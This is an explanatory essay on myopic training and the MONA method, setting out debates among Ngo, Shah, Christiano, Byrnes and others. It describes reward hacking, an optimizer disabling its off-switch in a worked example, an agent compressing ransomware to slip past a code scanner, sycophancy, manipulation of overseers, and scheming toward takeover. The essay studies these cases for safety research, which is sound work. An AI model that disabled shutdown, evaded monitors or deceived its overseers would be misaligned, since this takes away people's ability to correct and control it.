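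A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. It can work faster and on a larger scale, and it can propose plans that the overseer would not have thought of but can recognize as worthwhile. In the loan experiment, the overseer and the agent began as the same model, and the agent's decisions improved with training. But part of the agent's feedback came from the correct labels, which an overseer judging real loans would not have so soon.

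According to the theorem on expert approval, an agent that uses the expert's values to choose its next action improves on the expert by only one step. Policy iteration would then measure the improved policy's values and repeat the step, but MONA forbids this because those values would come from the outcomes of the agent's own actions. The agent can improve further only when the overseer's predictions improve.

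We can't tell from these experiments how much performance MONA would lose in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks in which reward hacking was easy to provoke. They also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. Agents trained the ordinary way sometimes did this but did not settle on it, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues had attempted more realistic settings, but at the time they could not get ordinary multi-step training of language models to work well enough in them. They would like others to test MONA on tasks not selected for reward hacking.

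Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides could raise the limit on its performance. A Go player might approve an odd-looking move after hearing the reasons for it. But training would then reward any explanation that persuades the overseer, including explanations of bad moves, so single-step reward hacking would become more likely.

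## Does moving the foresight to the designer weaken the safety case for myopic AI?

Moving the foresight to the designer rules out the simplest version of the safety case, in which a myopic system is safe because nothing in its training concerns the future. When an overseer's approval reflects the long-run value of each action, training does concern the future, and safety depends on how the overseer determines that value. A narrower claim still holds, which is that the agent gets no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer did not foresee.

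A full safety case for a myopically trained agent needs four steps. Adding a subsidy leaves the first intact but makes the other three harder to defend.

| Step in the safety case | With immediate reward alone | When approval carries long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains nothing from later states | True by design | Still true if the overseer only predicts |
| The approval does not reward dangerous actions | There is no approval | Depends on what the forecasts favour |
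| The trained system reasons as its objective suggests | Training gives it little reason to think ahead | Thinking ahead helps it earn approval |
| Nothing else in the system restores long-range optimization | Depends on the rest of the system | The source of the forecasts may do so |

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against the case in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues credit for one of their doubts about MONA. Ngo starts from the subsidy argument. A myopic agent can compete with an ordinary one on long tasks only if its supervisor can predict how well each action serves long-term goals, whereas ordinary training requires the supervisor only to recognize a good outcome. Ngo estimates that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if its designers had needed to understand the merits of each move before training the program to play it. The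 handicap is smaller for an agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories, because later rewards add less to the evaluation there.

Ngo would accept this cost for a clear gain in safety, but doesn't find one.

### Any approval can be rewritten as a reward

Let M(s, a) be the total score that a myopic agent receives for action a in state s. Ngo shows that a far-sighted agent has the same best policy if its reward is

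R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman equation with M in place of Q*, rearranged to give the reward. Suppose the overseer in the machine example scores each action by its long-run value. The equivalent rewards are then the original rewards. For a Good machine, the formula gives 60 − 0.9 × 60 = 6 for maintaining and 55 − 0.9 × 50 = 10 for running. For a Worn machine, it gives 47 − 0.9 × 50 = 2 for running and 50 − 0.9 × 60 = −4 for repairing.

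The formula also works for scores that don't encode long-run value. With payments of 4.01 for maintaining and 6.01 for repairing, the scores in Good are 10.01 for maintaining and 10 for running, and the scores in Worn are 2.01 for repairing and 2 for running. The equivalent rewards are about 1.0 for maintaining, 8.2 for running a Good machine, −7.0 for repairing and 0.2 for running a Worn one. An agent with γ = 0.9 and these rewards also maintains Good machines and repairs Worn ones.

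Ngo concludes that the same kinds of thinking succeed under both methods, because a myopic agent can find the action with the highest Q* value by working out how to reach well-rewarded states. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, defended myopic training against Ngo but accepted that it need not produce myopic reasoning.

### What an accurate forecast rewards

An agent that earns a reward for every berry it collects gains from acquiring land and tools, and from stopping anyone who tries to switch it off. AI safety researchers call such aims *convergent instrumental goals* because they help with almost any final goal. Ngo points out that a supervisor who correctly predicts how many berries each action will lead to, and approves actions on that basis, will approve of the same steps.

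Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance after each step that somebody switches the machine off for good. While maintaining a Good machine, the optimizer can permanently disable the switch at a one-off cost of 5. Disabling it is worth 6 − 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 55. Maintaining the machine and leaving the switch alone for today is worth 6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 55 = 50.6. An optimizer whose score equals long-run value therefore disables the switch at the first opportunity, even though its own objective doesn't include tomorrow's reward. This happens even with an accurate forecast, because the reward counts output and gives no weight to people's ability to stop the machine.

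Shah replies that a supervisor who sees an agent trying to take over the world to collect berries will disapprove, and the agent will stop. In the machine example, an overseer could take 24 off the score for disabling the switch, and the myopic optimizer would leave the switch alone. But Ngo answers that a reward function can also penalize unauthorized gains in power, if the designer is equally able to notice them. Ngo is right in this example, because subtracting 24 from a far-sighted agent's reward makes disabling the switch worth 31, slightly less than the 31.6 it gets from maintaining the machine until somebody switches it off.

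The two methods can therefore be equally safe against a danger the designer has noticed, but they may still differ in safety when the designer has made a mistake.

### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah grants that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. In ordinary training the agent does the predicting, and people can't trust it to choose what they would consider good. Shah mainly argues that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval probably won't. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles. Shah argues that a person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

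Suppose a mistake adds 6 to the reward for repairing a Worn machine. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.9 will then run a Good machine, repair it at the next step and repeat. This cycle appears to be worth 62.1, more than the 60 from maintaining the machine, but its true value is 33.7. Now suppose the same mistake adds 6 to a myopic optimizer's score for repairing, and its other scores are correct. In Worn it compares 56 with 47 and repairs the machine, as it should. A mistake in one state's scores can affect only the choice made in that state, so in Good the optimizer still compares 60 with 55 and maintains the machine.

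By Ngo's formula, these mistaken scores also have an equivalent reward, in which running a Good machine earns 55 − 0.9 × 56 = 4.6 instead of 10. This reduction exactly cancels the attraction of the overvalued repair. A designer who overvalues repairs by accident would not make this correction. The formula shows that every set of approval scores has an equivalent reward, but not that people would make equally harmful mistakes when writing either one.

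Ngo answers that the error to worry about is in the process that produces the approvals. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that a repair earns 2 instead of −4 but calculates everything else correctly. That one false belief distorts the scores in both states. The overseer now forecasts 62.1 for running a Good machine and 61.9 for maintaining it, so the myopic optimizer runs the machine, as the far-sighted agent did.

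Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought a useful definition of myopic training should cover only training in which small errors in the objective are unlikely to create huge errors in outcomes. Independent mistakes in separate judgements would be acceptable, but a wrong conclusion about human values that influenced many later judgements would be as bad as an error in ordinary training. Demski did not know how to make this definition precise.

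The disagreement is partly about how independent an overseer's judgements are. Alex Turner compared two AIs. One maximizes a reward for Turner having a fun day, and the other maximizes Turner's approval of each action, which depends on whether the action seems likely to lead to a fun adventure. Turner argued that the second AI could seize power only if many partly independent judgements favoured the steps of a takeover. Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent, since each is a judgement about whether the action will lead to a fun adventure.

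Turner also objected to drawing conclusions about danger from the conversion alone. If a designer scored every action at random, the resulting behaviour would be optimal for some reward, yet nobody should expect that agent to seek power. Any prediction about an approval-trained agent has to take into account how the overseer computes approval.

One such fact is whether the overseer judges actions only by their consequences. Shah thinks people mostly follow habits and heuristics, and calculate consequences only for something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and Shah doubts they do so by predicting outcomes. An overseer who also rejects deceptive or unauthorized actions on principle may still stop a harmful plan when its predicted outcomes look good. Ngo expects overseers will have to rely on outcomes anyway if they want agents to find new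 strategies, because nobody has habits for evaluating those.

The machine example suggests that each side is right under different conditions. Approval is safer when its errors are scattered or when the overseer uses standards that don't come from the forecast. If the overseer computes every score from one flawed model of the world, the subsidy brings back the flaws of ordinary training.

### Differences before training is finished

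Two training methods with the same best policy can still produce different agents, because training never tries every possibility and usually stops short of the best policy. As in MONA's coding task, a myopic agent may find a high-reward sequence of actions by chance, but training gives the early steps no credit for the later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case they think might be possible in the near future. An agent trained to make money discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware. Its overseer did not anticipate this, but has a system that scans outgoing code, and the training penalizes anything the scanner catches. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. In MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because it doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer, and this holds even if the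 overseer never thought about compression.

A sceptic argued that MONA would not be worth using for the AI systems that first speed up safety research, since those probably won't have dangerous long-term problems that people can't see. One of MONA's developers replied with a hypothetical coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. Nobody notices, and when the programs later fail, people blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company then tried MONA, it might find that the new agent's code caused fewer bugs, and so learn that MONA helps without having identified the original problem.

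Ngo accepts that the equivalence fails if an agent can interfere with its own training. If interfering at certain steps raises its reward, a far-sighted agent has a reason to seek out those steps, whereas a myopic agent learns to interfere only when it happens to reach them. But Ngo thinks an agent is very unlikely to discover such tampering by accident if its designers take basic precautions, so an agent that tampers must already have intended to. MONA's camera experiment provides little evidence about how likely accidental discovery is. The researchers compared horizons by value iteration, which considers every action in every state, so the agents did not have to discover by chance that they could block the camera.

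Foresight is also easier to inspect when it comes from the designer than when it comes from optimization. Myopic training with approval uses what Farquhar and colleagues call *foresight-via-reward*, which lets a person ask why an action received a high score and reject the reason before the agent trains on that score. Ordinary training mostly uses *foresight-via-optimization*, in which later rewards reinforce earlier actions without anyone having to state a reason.

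Ngo responds that any bad behaviour a supervisor could notice during myopic training would be just as visible during ordinary training, if the supervisor watched as carefully. On this view, myopia at most forces supervisors to pay attention. That seems right about behaviour, but an overseer who has to justify each approval also leaves a record of reasons that others can check.

The advantage shrinks if a neural network trained to imitate the overseer supplies the approvals, because the network's reasons are as hard to read as the agent's. Heath cites earlier work on such learned rewards, in which stronger optimization first improved performance by the true standard and then worsened it.

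### Should the overseer wait for the results?

If an agent sends an email, its overseer may not know whether sending it was a good idea until the reply arrives. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email zero reward, then give a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and the training procedure passes the credit back to the email. But a myopic agent needs a score for the email itself.

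Shah points out that the overseer could let the whole episode play out before approving or disapproving of each action. Ngo calls this *semi-myopia* and agrees that it would make myopic agents more competitive. For example, the overseer could judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacted, or a business idea after people had tried it.

It would also remove much of the protection. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that together fool the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful. An overseer who looks at the whole episode will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them, as ordinary training would. Shah agrees that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before judging. The loan experiment is direct evidence for this concern, because reward hacking returned when approval came from a frozen model's later decision.

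Hindsight can still help against other problems. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and co-authors to show overseers simulated outcomes to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A flattering answer is a single-step hack, and its faults may be easier to see when the overseer knows its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep using foresight and address single-step hacks with other methods, because hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible.

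The overseer can wait only for results that arrive soon, such as a reply to an email. The overseer then has to decide whether better information is worth giving the agent more time to influence the judgement.

### Can a prediction be manipulated?

Ngo argues that refusing to look at the results doesn't fully protect the supervisor. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a book that would sell well but also contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction and is influenced by it. The supervisor then gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score, which reinforces the agent's habit of planning to manipulate.

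A supervisor would be immune to the propaganda if its predictions were too vague to contain it, but Ngo thinks such predictions would also be too vague to train a capable agent. To supervise building a rocket, for example, the supervisor would have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Engineering usually depends on details more than persuasion does, so predictions detailed enough for building rockets should also be detailed enough to reproduce the propaganda.

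This argument assumes that each approval requires a new prediction of everything that follows. An overseer could instead judge the rocket's design as one step. After approving the design, the overseer can approve a bolt because it matches the drawing, without imagining the finished rocket. Dividing the work this way is harder for a novel, whose effect on readers depends on the whole, and perhaps for business strategy too. So the danger of manipulated predictions probably varies a lot between tasks.

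### Approval-directed agents and stronger overseers

MONA draws on Paul Christiano's proposal in *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagines an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to actually rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once.

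Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because an action has to look good to both. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. The imagined Hugh can have much more time than a real decision would allow, along with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, so that the whole system plays better than Hugh could. Arthur can also help build a better overseer for his successor.

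In Christiano's view, this design "fails gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a lazy agent, and people soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a reason to hide the problem. Christiano adds in *Act based agents* that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. These arguments are convincing for careless errors and gross harms, but weaker for an action that Hugh studies closely and still misjudges, because Arthur will predict the mistaken approval and act on it.

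How Hugh chooses his ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano proposes ratings that reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. With ratings of 1 for crossing safely, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of about zero, so Arthur takes the detour.

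The bridge limits how far a designer can rely on the weak version of the subsidy argument. Payments only had to rank the machine's actions correctly because the optimizer knew what it would be paid. When an agent is unsure which action the overseer will rank first, the sizes of the ratings matter too.

Shah also relies on an overseer that is stronger than the agent. In *iterated amplification*, a person uses AI assistants to oversee the training of the next, more capable AI. In *debate*, two AIs argue before a judge, and the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater. The reason to train the agent in both methods is that the overseer is too slow to do the work itself. Ngo considers amplification an important research area but sees no reason for the amplified overseer to give approvals to a myopic agent instead of rewards to a far-sighted one.

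One participant in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post proposed combining debate with MONA. A human rater would compare two possible next steps while AI debaters pointed out problems, such as a step that only rephrases something from much earlier in the work. The rater would mark down a step they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. The participant conceded that a sufficiently capable AI might confuse the rater completely, but argued that it would be easier to fool a person about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step.

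Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly finds that myopic training with approval significantly limits an agent's opportunities to exploit flaws in the reward, but reduces performance somewhat. It adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

Steven Byrnes doubts that amplification will work well but wants to save Christiano's basic idea. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he contrasts an agent that wants a high rating in the future with one that checks each plan against the overseer's present views. The first agent has a reason to deceive or brainwash the overseer, while the second rejects that plan because the overseer would hate it now. Byrnes thinks pride works this way in people. Someone who values honesty because a person they admire values it will be reluctant to trick that person into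 thinking they are honest, even if the trick were certain to work.

This arrangement needs even more foresight from the overseer than MONA does. Byrnes estimates that plans would have to be evaluated billions or trillions of times, so a learned model has to replace the overseer, and nobody knows what happens when the model's judgement differs from the overseer's. An agent inventing new technology will also consider plans in terms that the overseer has never heard of, and neither the overseer nor a faithful model of the overseer can evaluate those plans. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to solve either problem.

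### Copying the overseer instead of pleasing them

Hubinger objected to Ngo's premise that somebody has to judge the agent's effects, because an agent can instead be trained to imitate its overseer. The overseer produces their own best answer, and training reduces the difference between that answer and the agent's. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own answer but never has to predict the consequences of the agent's. Training then rewards a manipulative sentence only if the overseer would have written it too.

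Hubinger would make the agent more capable than one person by having it imitate *HCH*, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Long-run value still shapes the answers that the agent copies, since the person in HCH presumably gives answers that seem good for long-term goals. Ngo called the argument reasonable but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

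Demski objected on different grounds, arguing that an agent that perfectly imitates a far-sighted learner behaves like one, so calling the imitation myopic would not make it safer. Hubinger replied that the imitator and the learner could differ internally. A system trying to copy the learner would reproduce even its odd habits, while a system pursuing the learner's goal would drop them.

The dispute resumed in a later discussion, where several people presented their understanding of the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment. They argued that if the model being copied can plan far ahead, a copy accurate enough to be useful would also be dangerous. Hubinger proposed copying something that would not deceive anyone. HCH might meet that condition but be far too slow to run, which is why one would train a fast imitation of it. Those arguing Yudkowsky's side doubted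 that the imitation would be accurate enough, and expected its flaws to become deadly when people used it for vast amounts of work.

Imitation therefore addresses Ngo's point about judging the agent's effects, and to that extent avoids the danger of rewarding whatever fools the judge, but doubt remains about what the trained system will really be trying to do.

### Long-term goals that the training did not ask for

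A system can acquire long-term goals even if its training never rewards them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. If a company gives a model a particular character by other means, the model may pursue reward hacks that MONA did not encourage. They add in their post on MONA that a model might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to its goals. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but they offer no guarantee against it.

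A commenter on the post compared a myopic agent to a series of generations, each with its own interests. A generation may try to constrain the next one, or to stop it from constraining later ones. The MONA team hoped there would be little such conflict, because the overseer is supposed to make long-term plans possible, but thought a bad enough overseer could cause it.

Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that rewards based only on outward behaviour will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to take over. No designer can police training perfectly, so the AI will sometimes earn reward for breaking the spirit of the rules without being caught. Byrnes compares this to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then wants to climb the highest mountain in the world, a desire the parents can't prevent even though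 they can easily stop the child from going there.

Shah answered that rewards depend on what an AI did over some limited period, so training should favour secret power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period. In 2025 these periods were short, even in ordinary training. Myopic training would keep them short, but another participant expected valuable tasks to lengthen them to a year or even ten. Byrnes did not accept the link between the length of training feedback and the length of an AI's plans, at least for AI that learns as the human brain does. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, whose thirty-year career plan is longer than he has been alive. Shah agreed that short-term training might accidentally produce long-term desires, but thought this supported only the claim that "this might happen", not a prediction of doom.

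Even an AI that cares only about reward may look beyond the present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) examines AIs that want to do well by the standards of their training, and considers how much its assessments would change if such an AI also had a slight desire for long-term power. It speculates that some of these AIs might help a future AI take over because they expect that AI to reward them for it retroactively. This applies most directly to AIs that value later rewards, but the essay also mentions Joe Carlsmith's related speculation about a myopic AI that believes it is in a simulation. An overseer who sets every approval correctly would still not control the reward that such an AI expects.
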